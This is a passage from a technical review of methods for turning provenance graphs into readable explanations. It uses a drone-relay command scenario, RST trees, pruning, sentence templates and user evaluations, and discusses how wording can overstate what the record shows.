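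The applicant doesn't learn the score or the threshold, so cannot tell that 36 more points would have changed the result. Leaving these out may suit a bank that wants to protect its scoring method, but it makes the decision harder to contest. Tsakalakis and colleagues concede that applicants would probably need more information, such as the weight of each factor, which their provenance record did not capture. The samples also contain a small inconsistency, describing the same payment record as "late" in the applicant's text and "missed" in the staff's. A generator that reads the payment's type from the graph for both audiences should avoid this mistake.

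The staff's text can answer a why-not question about the £10,000 loan because an expert listed rejected alternatives as required content and somebody made sure the system recorded them. The relay graph could not answer that kind of question, but the same method would have exposed the gap. If the requirement had said that the operator must learn which job the second vehicle gave up, the engineer would have looked for the abandoned job in a sample graph, found no node for it, and changed the template before anyone flew a mission. Huynh and colleagues made 13 corrections of this kind, going back to revise earlier work when they found a missing item or a mistake.

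Their evaluation measured engineering effort in the credit case and in a second case, a local authority's allocation of school places:

| | Credit | School places |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation requirements | 7 | 4 |
| Sentences | 34 | 12 |
| Provenance templates | 11 | 7 |
| Provenance queries | 11 | 4 |
| Explanation plans | 22 | 11 |
| Estimated person-days | 29.6 | 3.2 |
| Hours per sentence | 6.5 | 2 |

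Huynh and colleagues consider two hours per sentence the more typical figure, because they were still building parts of the software during the credit case. They call it an upper bound, since better tools would speed up the work. But the three engineers co-wrote the paper and knew the method well, so a newcomer would probably need longer. The times are estimates based on the dates of the first and last saved changes and the share of each engineer's week spent on the project. They exclude writing the requirements and connecting the service to a live system, and the decisions came from simulations.

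Eight people at a credit reference agency and four in a school admissions team gave feedback on the explanations. In the focus groups that Tsakalakis and colleagues report, every participant said the explanations went further than their organisation's existing ones. The participants were staff who produce explanations or answer enquiries, so the result does not show that a rejected applicant or a disappointed parent would understand the explanations.

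The method suits decisions that recur in the same form, such as loan decisions. A command system also has chains of events that nobody foresaw, so no expert has written an example text for them. A general walk through the graph can still explain these events, although in a less tailored way. A designer could write plans for common events such as relays and use the general walk for the rest.

### Grouping nodes with similar histories

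Some questions have no single starting node. An operator who takes over a shift may ask what the system has been doing all morning, and the answer could involve most of the graph. A program then has to condense the graph before it writes any sentences.

*Aggregation by Provenance Types* (Moreau, 2015) groups nodes that came about in the same way. A node's level-0 type is its basic type, such as entity or activity. Each higher level adds one link of history. An activity that used an entity has the level-1 type used(Entity), and something that such an activity produced has the level-2 type wasGeneratedBy(used(Entity)). Two nodes belong to the same group exactly when they have the same set of types from level 0 to level k, a maximum that the designer sets. The program merges each group into one node and records how many nodes and links it merged.

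Suppose the policy checker ran forty checks in an hour. Each check used its own track report and the shared range policy, and two of the checks raised an alert. The graph has 84 nodes and 122 links. With k = 1 and only PROV's three basic types, it shrinks to four groups joined by three links:

| Group | Shared history | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Track reports and range policy | An entity with no recorded past | 41 |
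| Policy checks | An activity that used an entity and had a responsible PROV agent | 40 |
| Alerts | An entity that an activity generated | 2 |
| Policy checker | A PROV agent | 1 |

A program could use this to write "The policy checker ran 40 checks and raised two alerts", which summarises the hour well in one line. But the grouping has merged the range policy with the track reports. A designer can prevent that by labelling nodes as "track report" or "policy" before grouping.

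The summary also doesn't show which two reports led to the alerts. A higher k would not help, because the types describe a node's past, and a report that led to an alert has the same past as one that didn't. Moreau mentions that types could also follow links forward in time. With the labels, forward links and k = 2, the two reports that led to the alerts would form their own group.

Grouping can also create false paths. In the summary, tracing back from the alerts leads to all forty track reports, even though each alert depended on only one. To answer a "why" question, a program should trace the full graph before grouping the results.

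Moreau tested the method on six graphs. With k = 2, it reduced the number of nodes three- to tenfold in five of them. These figures exclude PROV agents, which were often too few to group. The exception was a record of people editing a document, where few steps resembled each other. Computing time grows in proportion to graph size but can grow exponentially with k, so low values of k are more practical, and they also give more concise results.

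One of the six graphs came from a project in which volunteers mapped evacuation routes. When Moreau discussed its summary with the expert who had produced the record, they found that one group contained two activities, drawing a route and voting. Both used a building and had a user responsible for them, so they had the same type. An explanation based on that group could have counted drawings as votes. The counts also revealed an unusually rare link, which led them to a special case in which a vote against one route also counted against the set of routes that contained it.

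*Provenance Graph Kernel* (Marzagão et al., 2020) uses a similar idea to compare whole graphs. A graph kernel is a function that scores how alike two graphs are. This one counts the nodes of each type in a graph, so graphs with similar counts score as similar. A program could use these scores to find the one relay episode out of fifty that unfolded differently and describe it in full.

### Factorising and counting repeated reasons

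A result can also have many overlapping reasons. *Explaining Natural Language Query Results* (Deutch, Frost and Gilad, 2020) addresses this for databases that people query in ordinary language. It writes an answer's provenance as a sum of products, with one product for each combination of facts that supports the answer, and then shortens the expression by factorising it, as in school algebra.

For example, an operator might ask which vehicles left their jobs that morning because of the range policy. One vehicle did so three times, twice to relay for drone A and once for drone B. With p for the policy, A and B for the drones, and t₁ to t₃ for the times, the full expression has nine symbols and the factorised one has six:

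p·A·t₁ + p·A·t₂ + p·B·t₃ = p·(A·(t₁ + t₂) + B·t₃)

The factorised version corresponds to a shorter sentence: "Because of the range policy, this vehicle left its job to relay for drone A at 9:10 and 9:40 and for drone B at 10:15." The shortest factorisation may nest the facts in an order that doesn't fit the grammar of the question, so Deutch and colleagues look for the shortest one whose structure matches the question, and reuse the question's wording in the answer.

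A program can also summarise each factorisation by replacing the items inside a bracket with their number. The sentence could become "This vehicle left its job three times to relay for two drones." The operator would then no longer learn that drone A needed help twice, which could be a sign that its route should change. Deutch and colleagues report experiments indicating that the method scales and a user study supporting the quality of the answers. Those answers concerned database queries, where the system can identify exactly which facts support a result. A provenance graph with only "used" links doesn't contain enough information to do this.

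### Splitting a log into segments

Grouping discards the order of events, which an operator taking over a shift may need. *From Data Dump to Digestible Chunks* (Block, Honeycutt and colleagues, 2024) keeps the order and divides a log into stages. It uses logs of intelligence analysts searching and reading documents, and aims to help one analyst take over from another.

Block and colleagues' program represents each document, search and note by its characteristic words, giving more weight to words that are rare elsewhere. It cuts the session where the material before and after differs most, then cuts the resulting pieces in the same way. They chose ten cuts after internal testing, which gives eleven segments. Each segment becomes a card that shows the analyst's searches, the documents they opened, and the people and places those documents mention most.

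They applied the method to five datasets. Three came from 24 sessions in which participants investigated fictional mysteries for about 150 minutes each. The fourth came from eight people analysing recordings of President Nixon's phone calls, and the fifth covered 24 hours of searches by a real intelligence office. The documents behind those searches were secret, so the method could use only information about the searches to place its cuts. Reviewers who had worked as analysts for the US Department of Defense found that the cards displayed the key events, but they wanted more prominent justifications. A list of searches and documents doesn't record why an analyst looked at them, so the reasons have to come from another source.

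The method should transfer fairly easily to language-model agents, because their prompts, files and tool results are mostly text. A command system's log contains many positions and status codes, so a designer would probably do better to cut it at the start and end of each play or mission.

Any cut can separate a cause from its effect. For example, an operator might allow automatic relays at 9:00, in a segment about preparing the mission, and the system might re-task a vehicle at 11:40, in a segment about the suspect craft. The second card would leave out the permission that explains why the system acted without asking. Segments can help answer "What has it been doing?", but a program should use the full graph to answer "Why did it do that?"

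## Mapping provenance relations onto rhetorical structure

After a program selects a few statements from the graph, it must still determine which one the explanation is about and how the others support it. Allied IMPACT's developers handled this by converting the selected part of the graph into a rhetorical tree.

Wark and colleagues divided the work into two stages to explore different options. In the first stage, a program maps the PROV records to a tree that covers the episode at several levels of detail. In the second, it prunes the tree and renders what remains as speech, text and graphics. The pruning depends on a model of the operator's likely information needs, earlier use of the system and current workload. The same tree can therefore produce different explanations for an operator who has watched the drone all morning and one who has just switched from another vehicle.

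### From a focus node to a tree

The first stage starts from a focus node, which is the entity or PROV agent that the explanation is about. In outline, the program works like this:

1. It makes a statement about the focus node. This is the nucleus of the whole tree.
2. It follows the node's PROV relations to the items connected to it.
3. It makes a statement about each item and attaches it as a satellite, with a relation that describes its role.
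4. It treats each satellite as a new nucleus and repeats steps 2 and 3 until the record runs out or it reaches a limit.

Each level down adds more about the entities and PROV agents that influenced the focus node.

The table below lists AIM's five relations. Preparation, background and elaboration are standard in RST, and their definitions follow the RST site's *Introduction to RST*. Continuation and conclusion are not on the site's list, and Wark and colleagues name them without defining them, so their definitions here are the plainest reading of their names.

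| Relation | What the satellite does | Example from the relay case |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Leads the reader to expect the nucleus and helps them interpret it | A vehicle has changed jobs. |
| Background | Helps the reader understand the nucleus | A range policy limits how far the drone may go. |
| Elaboration | Adds information to the nucleus | The plan monitor had requested a relay. |
| Continuation | Carries the account on to the next event | The task manager then called a relay play. |
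| Conclusion | Closes the account | You don't need to do anything. |

Another account of the system adds a sixth relation, initialization.

In AIM, the relation also determines where a satellite goes in the sequence. RST does not fix the order, although some orders are more likely than others for each relation. The examples below put preparation and background satellites before the nucleus and all other satellites after it.

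None of the five relations means "because". That suits a record made of "used" and "wasGeneratedBy" links, but the program cannot justify writing "because" from the tree alone.

### The relay case from the tasking's perspective

The relay graph needs four derivation links before a program can follow one entity to the next:

| No. | Relation | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | wasDerivedFrom(e5, e4) | The new tasking came from the relay request. |
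| 12 | wasDerivedFrom(e4, e3) | The relay request came from the alert. |
| 13 | wasDerivedFrom(e3, e1) | The alert came from the track report. |
| 14 | wasDerivedFrom(e3, e2) | The alert came from the range policy. |

Wark and colleagues designed their mapping so that each level of the tree summarises another step in the derivation of the entities. AIM built elaborations and continuations partly from wasDerivedFrom and wasAttributedTo links. The paper doesn't give a rule for every PROV relation, however, so the rules below are illustrative:

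- An entity, the activity that generated it and the PROV agent responsible for that activity together make one statement.
- If the current entity derives from an earlier one, the earlier one becomes an elaboration. If the earlier one is a standing rule, it becomes background instead.
- If a later entity derives from the focus node, it becomes a continuation.
- Preparation and conclusion come from stock sentences that the designer wrote, not from links.

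When the new tasking is the focus node, these rules produce the following tree. Each indented line is a satellite of the nearest line above it that is indented one level less.

- Nucleus: The task manager called a relay play and re-tasked a second vehicle. (e5)
  - Preparation: A vehicle has changed jobs.
  - Elaboration: The plan monitor had requested a communications relay. (e4)
    - Elaboration: The policy checker had warned that the surveillance drone was about to go out of communications range. (e3)
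      - Background: A range policy limits how far the drone may go. (e2)
      - Elaboration: A track report had given the drone's position and heading. (e1)

The explanation has no conclusion because the relay graph contains nothing to base one on. If the recorder had logged the working agreement, the program could have ended by reporting to the operator whether the relay needed their approval.

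The range policy (e2) and the track report have the same links in the graph. The policy check used both, and the alert derives from both. The program can treat the policy as background and the report as an elaboration only if e2 is labeled as a rule and a designer has decided that rules are background.

Another designer could reasonably have made the policy an elaboration as well. According to *Annotation Guidelines for Rhetorical Structure*, different readers can legitimately analyse the same text in somewhat different ways.

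### The same events from the plan monitor's perspective

The focus node can also be a PROV agent. Suppose an engineer suspects that the plan monitor asks for relays too readily. Starting from the plan monitor, the program reaches the activity it was responsible for (a2) and the request that this activity produced (e4). The request becomes the nucleus:

- Nucleus: The plan monitor requested a communications relay. (e4)
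  - Preparation: The plan monitor has acted on an alert.
  - Elaboration: The policy checker had warned that the surveillance drone was about to go out of communications range. (e3)
    - Background: A range policy limits how far the drone may go. (e2)
    - Elaboration: A track report had given the drone's position and heading. (e1)
  - Continuation: The task manager then called a relay play and re-tasked a second vehicle. (e5)

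Apart from the preparation, both trees contain the same five statements. They differ in what comes first and in what the program keeps when it shortens them. In the tasking's tree, the alert is two levels below the nucleus. In this tree, it is one level below, alongside the re-tasking, so the engineer can see what prompted the request and what followed from it even in a short version.

A PROV agent is a riskier focus than an entity because it can have very many links. The plan monitor may have been responsible for hundreds of activities since the morning, and a program that followed all of them would describe the whole shift. The program therefore needs a time window or a particular activity as well as the PROV agent's name.

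The developers published trees of this kind for the intelligence-report case. Wark and colleagues show the case from the perspective of the task of reassessing the aircraft's tasking. *Provenance narratives and visualisation to support understanding and trust* (Cunningham, Nowina-Krowicki and colleagues, 2019) shows it from the perspective of the operator, who is both a PROV agent in the graph and the person reading the explanation. Both papers show only the structure of the tree, without the sentences.

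### What pruning keeps and what it loses

The simplest way to prune is to cut off every branch below a certain level. For the tasking's tree, with the nucleus as level one, the operator would read one of these texts:

| Levels kept | Text |
|---|---|
| Two | A vehicle has changed jobs. The task manager called a relay play and re-tasked a second vehicle. The plan monitor had requested a communications relay. |
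| Three | A vehicle has changed jobs. The task manager called a relay play and re-tasked a second vehicle. The plan monitor had requested a communications relay. The policy checker had warned that the surveillance drone was about to go out of communications range. |
| Four | A vehicle has changed jobs. The task manager called a relay play and re-tasked a second vehicle. The plan monitor had requested a communications relay. A range policy limits how far the surveillance drone may go. The policy checker had warned that the drone was about to pass that limit. A track report had given its position and heading. |

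The warning in the longest version uses the phrase "that limit", which would make no sense if the program had cut the sentence about the policy. The program should therefore prune before choosing the words, which AIM's two stages allow.

Pruning works because removing a satellite also removes everything that depends on it. Each remaining statement still has its nucleus, and so has a role in the text.

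But coherence requires more than a role for every part. The RST site describes a coherent text as one with no non-sequiturs and no gaps, meaning that every part has an evident reason to be there and the reader has no sense that something is missing. The site adds that RST focuses on the evident roles. Pruning a rhetorical tree therefore avoids non-sequiturs but can leave gaps. Every sentence in the two-level text has a role, for example, but most operators would immediately ask why the plan monitor called for a relay.

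Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that when the graph is large and the operator has little time, the program may have to cut a great deal. They write that the shortened account may still convey the key points but can miss details that would have helped the operator understand the result and trust it to the right degree.

The system reduces the loss by keeping the full record available. It traverses the tree once, scoring each PROV agent and entity by its depth and position and marking which ones could appear expanded at the start. It then attaches the remaining information from the PROV records, so the user can open an item on an interactive timeline and see what the summary left out. This helps an operator who knows something is missing and has time to look.

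Depth is a crude measure of importance, though. In the tasking's tree, it ranks the plan monitor's request above the drone's approaching loss of contact, and most operators would rank them the other way round. A program could delete the request and attach the alert directly to the nucleus:

"A vehicle has changed jobs. The task manager called a relay play and re-tasked a second vehicle. The policy checker had warned that the surveillance drone was about to go out of communications range."

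This is as short as the two-level text and much more useful. The change is safe because an elaboration only has to add information about the nucleus, and the alert still does. If the relation had been "was a direct response to", the shortened tree would have been false. However, an operator who considers the relay a mistake can no longer see which component requested it.

As an alternative to depth, the timeline by Cunningham and colleagues can rank PROV agents by kind, for example people, then systems, then messages, and reveal one rank at a time. In the relay case, it would first show the operator who allowed automatic relays and then the software, provided the recorder had logged the working agreement.

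Both rankings can drop a detail that matters only because something is wrong with it. Suppose the track report was ten minutes old. Its age belongs with e1, on the lowest level of the tasking's tree, so the three-level text would leave that out and present the warning as if it reflected the drone's current position. The text would be coherent, and the operator would have no reason to ask for more. A designer can guard against this with a rule that overrides depth. If the graph included DIVE's confidence ratings, for example, the program could keep any item with a low rating and mention it next to the statement that relied on it.

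### When two paths lead to the same node

The relay graph turns into a tree easily because, starting from e5, a program can reach each entity by only one chain of derivations. If the plan monitor also read the track report to work out where the relay vehicle should fly, the graph would gain wasDerivedFrom(e4, e1). The program would then reach the track report twice, once directly from the relay request, on level three, and once through the alert, on level four.

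When the plan monitor and the policy checker both relied on the same track report, an explanation could mention the report separately for each decision. The operator might then conclude that two observations agreed, when both decisions depended on a single observation and were both wrong if it was.

If the program instead mentions the report only the first time it finds it, the report's place in the tree depends on the search order. A program that follows each chain to its end before starting another may find the report through the alert and place it on level four. One that completes each level before going deeper places it on level three, so the report remains if the tree is cut to three levels. Either way, the tree loses the link between the report and one of the two decisions.

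A better solution is to describe the report fully at its highest position in the tree and refer back to it elsewhere, as in "The policy checker used the same track report." That reference is a link across the tree, so the program has to store it separately. The program also has to put the full description first in the text.

Copying becomes impractical in larger graphs. For example, a graph might contain ten decisions in a row, each based on two items. Both items derive from the previous decision or, for the first decision, from a single report. The graph has only 31 entities, but the number of paths doubles with each decision, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths lead from the last decision back to the report. A program that made a copy for every path would mention the report 1,024 times.

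PROV graphs can also contain cycles, although Richardson (2018) found them in only a few of the valid graphs in the dataset used for *The Domain Agnostic Generation of Natural Language Explanations from Provenance Graphs*. A recursive program that entered a cycle would never finish unless it kept track of the nodes it had visited.

This problem is less common in ordinary prose. According to the RST site, the best analysis of a text sometimes combines several structures that don't form a tree together, but such cases are fairly rare.

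### Whether provenance needs RST

Richardson considered using Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST) to explain provenance graphs but decided against it. Richardson wanted a program that could explain any PROV graph, whatever its subject. Richardson argued that such a graph records what happened and who and what was involved, so a text about it would need only three relations: elaboration, list and sequence. These make up a small and, in Richardson's view, relatively inconsequential part of the theory. The program instead ordered its sentences by how the graph's nodes connect.

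Lange takes almost the opposite position, using rhetorical structure to add knowledge about the application and about presentation because PROV is such a spare model. In a command system, application knowledge would include policy and military doctrine, such as which jobs a relay may interrupt. Presentation knowledge would include the fact that an operator switching between vehicles needs to know the setting first.

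The relay case gives some support to both positions. With only Richardson's three relations, a program could write:

"The policy checker used a track report and the range policy. It warned that the surveillance drone was about to leave communications range. The plan monitor requested a relay. The task manager called a relay play and re-tasked a second vehicle."

A list joins the two inputs, a sequence joins the events, and elaborations add who was responsible for each. The resulting text is at least as clear as the text from the four-level tree, which describes events mostly in reverse order.

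The two approaches differ more when the program has to shorten the text. In RST, list and sequence have no satellites because no item is more central than the others, so they give the program no reason to drop one sentence before another. The tasking's tree does give it a reason, but in this case that reason owes little to RST, because each statement's level reflects the number of derivation links between it and e5. A program could make the same cuts by counting those links. Richardson's argument holds up well for a single chain of events.

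It is less convincing for the range policy, which PROV's links alone cannot distinguish from the track report. Someone who knows the work would present the policy as a standing rule that gives background, and would leave it out for the operator who wrote it. An explanation generator needs that knowledge too, but a designer could provide it without RST by labelling e2 as a policy and adding a rule such as "mention policies first, unless the reader wrote them".

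RST's own, more modest contribution is to make the designer give every statement a role and to keep those roles intact when the program prunes the explanation. This becomes more valuable as explanations grow and not all branches fit.

Richardson also saw uses for RST beyond the program in the thesis. One is summarizing a large graph, where comparisons matter. A good summary of the forty policy checks in the earlier grouping example might be "Two checks raised an alert, but the other 38 did not." The "but" expresses contrast, a standard RST relation. Another use is describing a revision, where a new version replaces an earlier one and the text has to place the two in time. If a new track report arrived, the explanation might say, "The drone had been heading out of range when the policy checker raised the alert. It has since turned back." Richardson found that sentence templates alone handled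 such cases poorly and suggested that RST could provide the missing information. AIM's five relations don't include contrast either, so its developers would have to add it before AIM could produce a summary like the one above.

No experiment has settled the question. Richardson argued against RST and rejected it without building a version that used it for comparison. AIM's developers showed that it could produce a structured explanation, but on a case that Cunningham and colleagues describe as deliberately simple and small enough to avoid problems of scale. A useful test would show operators the same branching episode as a pruned tree and as a plain sequence of equal length, then ask what they would do next.

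### Relations that claim more than the graph records

RST has many relations that would make the relay explanation read more naturally. Several of them would also add claims that are not in the graph. The definitions behind this table come from the RST site:

| Relation | Possible sentence | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| Volitional cause | The plan monitor requested a relay because the policy checker decided to raise an alert. | That the alert caused the request, and that raising it was a deliberate act |
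| Purpose | The task manager re-tasked the vehicle to keep contact with the drone. | A goal |
| Evidence | The drone was about to go out of range, as a track report shows. | That the operator might doubt the warning, will accept the report, and will believe the warning more after reading about it |
| Justify | You asked to hear about every re-tasking, so here is the latest. | That the writer has a right to raise the matter |

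RST has separate relations for causes that involve someone's deliberate action and causes that don't. Even if a derivation link counts as a cause, a program that uses these relations has to decide which kind a policy checker's alert is. PROV doesn't settle this, because it assigns responsibility to software without specifying whether software deliberates. If the program chose "volitional cause", the operator might think the policy checker had considered the situation, when it may only have compared a number with a limit.

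In RST, "Justify" supports the writer's right to say something. It does not show that an action was acceptable, so a designer who used it to defend the re-tasking would be misreading the relation.

The RST site analyses the title and abstract of a magazine article about Darwin's work as a geologist to show how much evidence relations assume about the reader. The text has five short units, joined by three evidence relations and one concession. Written out in full, those four relations amount to about sixteen claims about what the author thought readers believed and how the author wanted to influence them. For the relay, the provenance graph alone gives a program no basis for such claims, but AIM's model of the operator, which covers their prior knowledge and interactions with the system, could provide some.

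Elaboration, continuation and sequence are safer choices because they express so little, but readers still infer stronger relations themselves. Readers of the Darwin text understand his contribution to geology as evidence that he worked as a geologist, although the text never states this. The RST site treats such unstated relations as part of what a text communicates. Similarly, an operator who reads "The drone was about to go out of range. The task manager re-tasked a second vehicle." will almost certainly take the first event as the reason for the second.

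In the relay case, the causal inference is probably correct, and links 11 and 12 support it. It might not be correct in Aryan and Ekaputra's sample trace, but wording such as "The agent ran the tests. A policy then blocked a network command." still leads readers to infer a cause, even without a "because". Choosing a weaker rhetorical relation doesn't solve this. The program has to separate the two events in the text or add that the log records only their order.

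When an explanation needs to argue for a claim, the claim and its support can go in their own structure. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (2026) describes such a design for certification, where auditors must be able to check how a decision was supported. An argument graph holds the claims, the evidence linked to them and any explicit assumptions. A separate PROV record describes how the argument was produced, including which version of a language model drafted each part and which human reviewer approved or changed it.

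In the relay case, the argument graph could contain the claim that contact with the drone was worth more than the job the second vehicle gave up, and link it to the intelligence assessment of the suspect craft. The PROV record would then show who made the claim and when. AIM's method instead builds the rhetorical structure from the provenance record, so it can arrange what the recorder logged but cannot supply a judgement that nobody recorded. A judgement in a separate argument graph could still be wrong, but the operator would know who made it and could challenge it.

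## Wording and ordering the sentences with templates

A rhetorical tree gives each statement a role, but a program still has to turn the statement into a sentence. It usually does this with a template, a sentence pattern with blanks that the program fills from the graph. According to *Managing Provenance using Multimedia Narrative*, Allied IMPACT marked up each activity, entity and PROV agent with templates tied to its rhetorical structure. Researchers at the University of Southampton have published much more about how such templates work and what readers think of the results.

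### One template for each PROV relation

Packer and Moreau, in *Sentence Templating for Explaining Provenance*, describe a service for a ride-sharing application. The user picks one node, and the service writes a paragraph about it and draws the graph with everything outside the paragraph greyed out. Each kind of PROV statement has its own template. Three of them would describe the alert in the relay case like this:

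| Template | After filling |
|---|---|
| The {subject} is a {type} entity | The alert is a warning entity. |
| It was generated by the activity {activity} | It was generated by the activity policy check. |
| It was used by the activity {activity} | It was used by the activity plan monitoring. |

The text is accurate but reads like a printout of the database. Every "it" refers to the node the user picked, so the paragraph describes only the nodes directly linked to that one. An operator who wanted to know what the plan monitor did with the alert would have to ask again.

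Richardson, Moreau and Mott point out in *Beyond the graph* that just two templates can express any PROV graph, one for a node's type and one for a relation between two nodes. The relay graph would then take ten sentences like "The activity policy check used the entity track report."

Packer and Moreau's *Generating Narratives from Provenance Relationship Chains* describes a program that explains how two distant nodes connect. The program finds the shortest path between them and writes one sentence per link. A designer can change which path is shortest by making some links count as longer than others. Suppose the relay graph also attributed the alert directly to the policy checker. The shortest path from the alert to the checker would be that single link, and the text would leave out the policy check. If attribution counted as three links, the path would run through the policy check and the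 text would mention it.

For variety, the program picks each phrase at random from a short list, but some of the phrases differ in meaning. For the link "wasInformedBy", it chooses among "was informed by", "was initiated because of" and "was performed after". The phrase "was initiated because of" implies a cause, which "was performed after" does not. In the coding-agent trace described earlier, where a policy blocked a network command some time after a test run, the program could describe the same link as causal one time and only as a sequence the next.

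The published sample begins "The contents contained in rplan:85 was derived from the", followed by a 36-character code. Packer and Moreau attribute the text's stiffness to repeated phrases and long identifiers. They tried merging the chain into one sentence with a list, which made it shorter but no easier to read, because readers still couldn't tell what the codes stood for. They expected a larger vocabulary to make the text less repetitive but possibly less specific.

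The other extreme is to write sentences for one application, as Huynh and colleagues did for their credit explanations, spending several hours on each sentence. In *What's in a name*, Richardson, Moreau and Mott say that anyone building such a system at the time had to choose between templates that worked on all PROV graphs but read badly and templates that read well but covered very narrow cases. They put the ride-sharing service in the second group, although its published templates would work on any PROV graph and read as stiffly as those in the first. They wanted to produce readable English without writing new templates for each application.

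### Choosing sentences by what they cover

Richardson built that system for a doctoral thesis. It generates every sentence its templates allow and then picks a small set that together expresses the whole graph. Each template consists of three functions, shown here for a template that describes an activity together with its inputs, its output and the PROV agent responsible:

| Function | What it returns | For the policy check |
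|---|---|---|
| Bindings | The graph values that fill the blanks | Activity a1, inputs e1 and e2, output e3, the policy checker |
| Coverage | The coverage set, meaning the graph statements that the sentence expresses | Relations 1, 2, 3 and 8 |
| Text specification | The parts of the sentence and their grammar | Subject "policy checker", verb "raise" in the past tense, object "alert", and a phrase naming the inputs |

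The first version of the system had a simpler third function that pasted words into a string. With a text specification, the program can pass the sentence to SimpleNLG, an existing realiser that conjugates the verb, matches singular and plural, and adds capitals and full stops.

Once the program has all the candidate sentences and their coverage sets, it selects among them as follows:

1. If only one candidate expresses some relation, take that candidate.
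2. Otherwise, take the candidate with the largest coverage set.
3. Cross off the relations it covers and drop the other candidates that would repeat any of them. If dropping one would leave a relation with no candidate at all, put that one in the text too.
4. Repeat until every relation is covered.

Suppose the program has the combined template above and a basic template for single relations. On the relay graph, they produce three combined candidates and ten single ones. (Richardson's system also counts statements of each node's type, which this example leaves out.) The program takes the sentence about the policy check first, because it covers four relations, and drops the four single-relation sentences that would repeat it. The other two combined sentences follow:

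| Sentence | Relations covered |
|---|---|
| The policy checker raised an alert, using a track report and the range policy. | 1, 2, 3, 8 |
| The plan monitor requested a communications relay, using the alert. | 4, 5, 9 |
| The task manager re-tasked a second vehicle, using the relay request. | 6, 7, 10 |

The explanation now takes three sentences instead of ten. This depends on the bindings function gathering both inputs of the policy check into one list. A simple query for "an activity, an input, an output and a PROV agent" would return the policy check twice, once with the track report and once with the range policy. The program would keep one result, drop the other as a repeat, and put the second input in a short sentence of its own.

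Finding the smallest set of sentences is a version of the set-cover problem, and no known method for solving it stays fast on large graphs. Taking the largest candidate each time is a "greedy" shortcut that always finishes quickly but can choose more sentences than necessary.

Adding a good template can also make a text worse. A template for handovers, for example, would produce "The plan monitor acted on an alert from the policy checker" (relations 3, 4, 8 and 9) and "The task manager acted on a relay request from the plan monitor" (relations 5, 6, 9 and 10). Both read well, and both cover more relations than the combined sentences about the plan monitor and the task manager. But each overlaps with its neighbours, so choosing one eliminates several others, and the program has to cover the remaining relations with single-relation sentences. The relay text grows from three sentences to four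 or five, depending on how the program breaks the tie between the candidates that cover four relations.

The size of a coverage set doesn't measure importance either. Richardson left each application's developer to choose the content and designed the program to express everything it receives. If a graph contained forty routine checks, the program would describe all forty.

A template can also produce a sentence that states more than its coverage set contains. In Richardson's worked example, the program writes "Derek illustrated chart 1 from composition." The template's query requires only that an activity used the composition, produced the chart and was associated with Derek. The word "from" implies that the chart was derived from the composition, but the example graph has no derivation link. That is a safe guess for a chart, but in the earlier case of forty track reports, the same template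 could attribute an alert to any one of them. To avoid this, the relay sentences above use the clumsier "using".

### Taking words from identifiers

The combined template needs a verb, and PROV supplies only its own verbs, such as "used" and "generated". Labels are optional in PROV, so a program that must handle any graph can rely only on each node having an identifier. Identifiers are officially arbitrary codes, but developers tend to choose readable names, and Richardson and colleagues found that developers often name an activity with a verb or an "-ing" form.

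Their standard example is a graph in which an activity called "ex:baking" produced "ex:cake" and had "ex:john" associated with it. A general template that doesn't interpret these names produces "ex:cake was generated by ex:baking, which was associated with ex:John." If the program recognises "baking" as a form of "bake", the realiser can put the verb in the past tense and produce "John baked cake."

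The program splits the identifier into words, labels each word with its part of speech, and checks whether the template has the words it needs. If the program finds no verb, it uses the plain template instead.

Richardson developed the splitting rules on 2,637 identifiers from the university's public store of provenance graphs. The rules look for capitals, punctuation and digits, with some odd exceptions, such as one for surnames like McGuinness and one to avoid treating most of the word "feedback" as a hexadecimal number. The final rules split over 95% of the identifiers correctly, but Richardson had adjusted them on those same identifiers, so they would probably do worse on new ones.

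Labelling the words was harder. Richardson labelled all 15,169 by hand and compared the results with those of a standard tagger, a program trained to label words in ordinary prose. The tagger got 92.3% right. Since 82% of the words were nouns, a trivial rule that called anything with digits a number and everything else a noun would have scored higher, about 94.4%.

The trivial rule would never find a verb, though, and finding verbs was the reason for using a tagger. The tagger found 55% of the verbs (its recall), and only 27% of the words it labelled as verbs were actually verbs (its precision).

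Richardson emphasises the recall, since 55% is much better than nothing. For an explanation, the precision matters more. When the tagger misses a verb, the reader gets a stiff but accurate sentence from the plain template. When it invents one, the program has no reason to fall back and the reader gets something like the sentences below, all of which Richardson later showed to participants:

| Identifiers | Generated text |
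|---|---|
| SafePatient115.3, SafeDropPatient115.1 | 115 3 patient was safed |
| UpVote1043.0, ExecutionStep652 | Vote 1043 0 was executioned step |
| transporter92, TransportRadioactive106.1 | Transporter 92 transported 106 1 radioactive. |
| agent2, post_ride_request | 2 agent posted ride requests 1. |

Richardson attributes "safed" to the realiser's trouble with irregular verbs and gives "saved" as the correct form. But the identifiers contain the word "safe", so it seems more likely that the program treated an adjective as a verb. If so, "saved" would have made the sentence read more smoothly, but the record would not have supported it any better.

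In the last row, the realiser treats the number in a name as a quantity. An operator who supervises a dozen numbered vehicles could easily misread "2 drone".

The most serious and least conspicuous error in the table is the change from "UpVote" to "Vote", because readers can no longer tell which way somebody voted. Richardson suggests running the text through a grammar checker and replacing any faulty sentence with its plain version. This would probably catch "executioned", but not the missing "Up".

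A program can read a name correctly and still write a false sentence. If the relay graph called its first activity "policy_check" and the program took "check" as the verb, it could write "The policy checker checked an alert", even though the policy checker had produced the alert. Names can also go out of date as a system changes. Richardson accepts that no method based on identifiers can guarantee a factually correct explanation, but argues that the usual alternative, showing users the raw identifier, would mislead them just as much.

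A language model would be unlikely to make some of these mistakes, but it brings other risks. In a system like Allied IMPACT, the same team designs the recorder and the explanations, so a simpler remedy is to log a readable name for every node and a verb for every kind of activity. Guessing words from identifiers makes most sense for graphs that come from somebody else's software.

### How readers rated the sentences

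Richardson tested the richer sentences on 15 people, most of them from the university's electronics and computer science department. Each saw the same 15 pairs of sentences in random order. Both sentences in a pair described the same part of a graph, but only one used words extracted from the identifiers. The participants rated each sentence from 1 to 6 for grammar, fluency and ease of understanding, and chose the better explanation in each pair.

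They preferred the richer sentence in 56.4% of the 225 judgements, the plainer one in 29.3%, and neither in 14.2%. The richer sentences also had a median rating of 5 on all three scales, against 4 for the plainer ones, and the differences were statistically significant. Richardson had expected the richer sentences to score lower on grammar, because the plain templates were known to be grammatical and the richer ones sometimes weren't.

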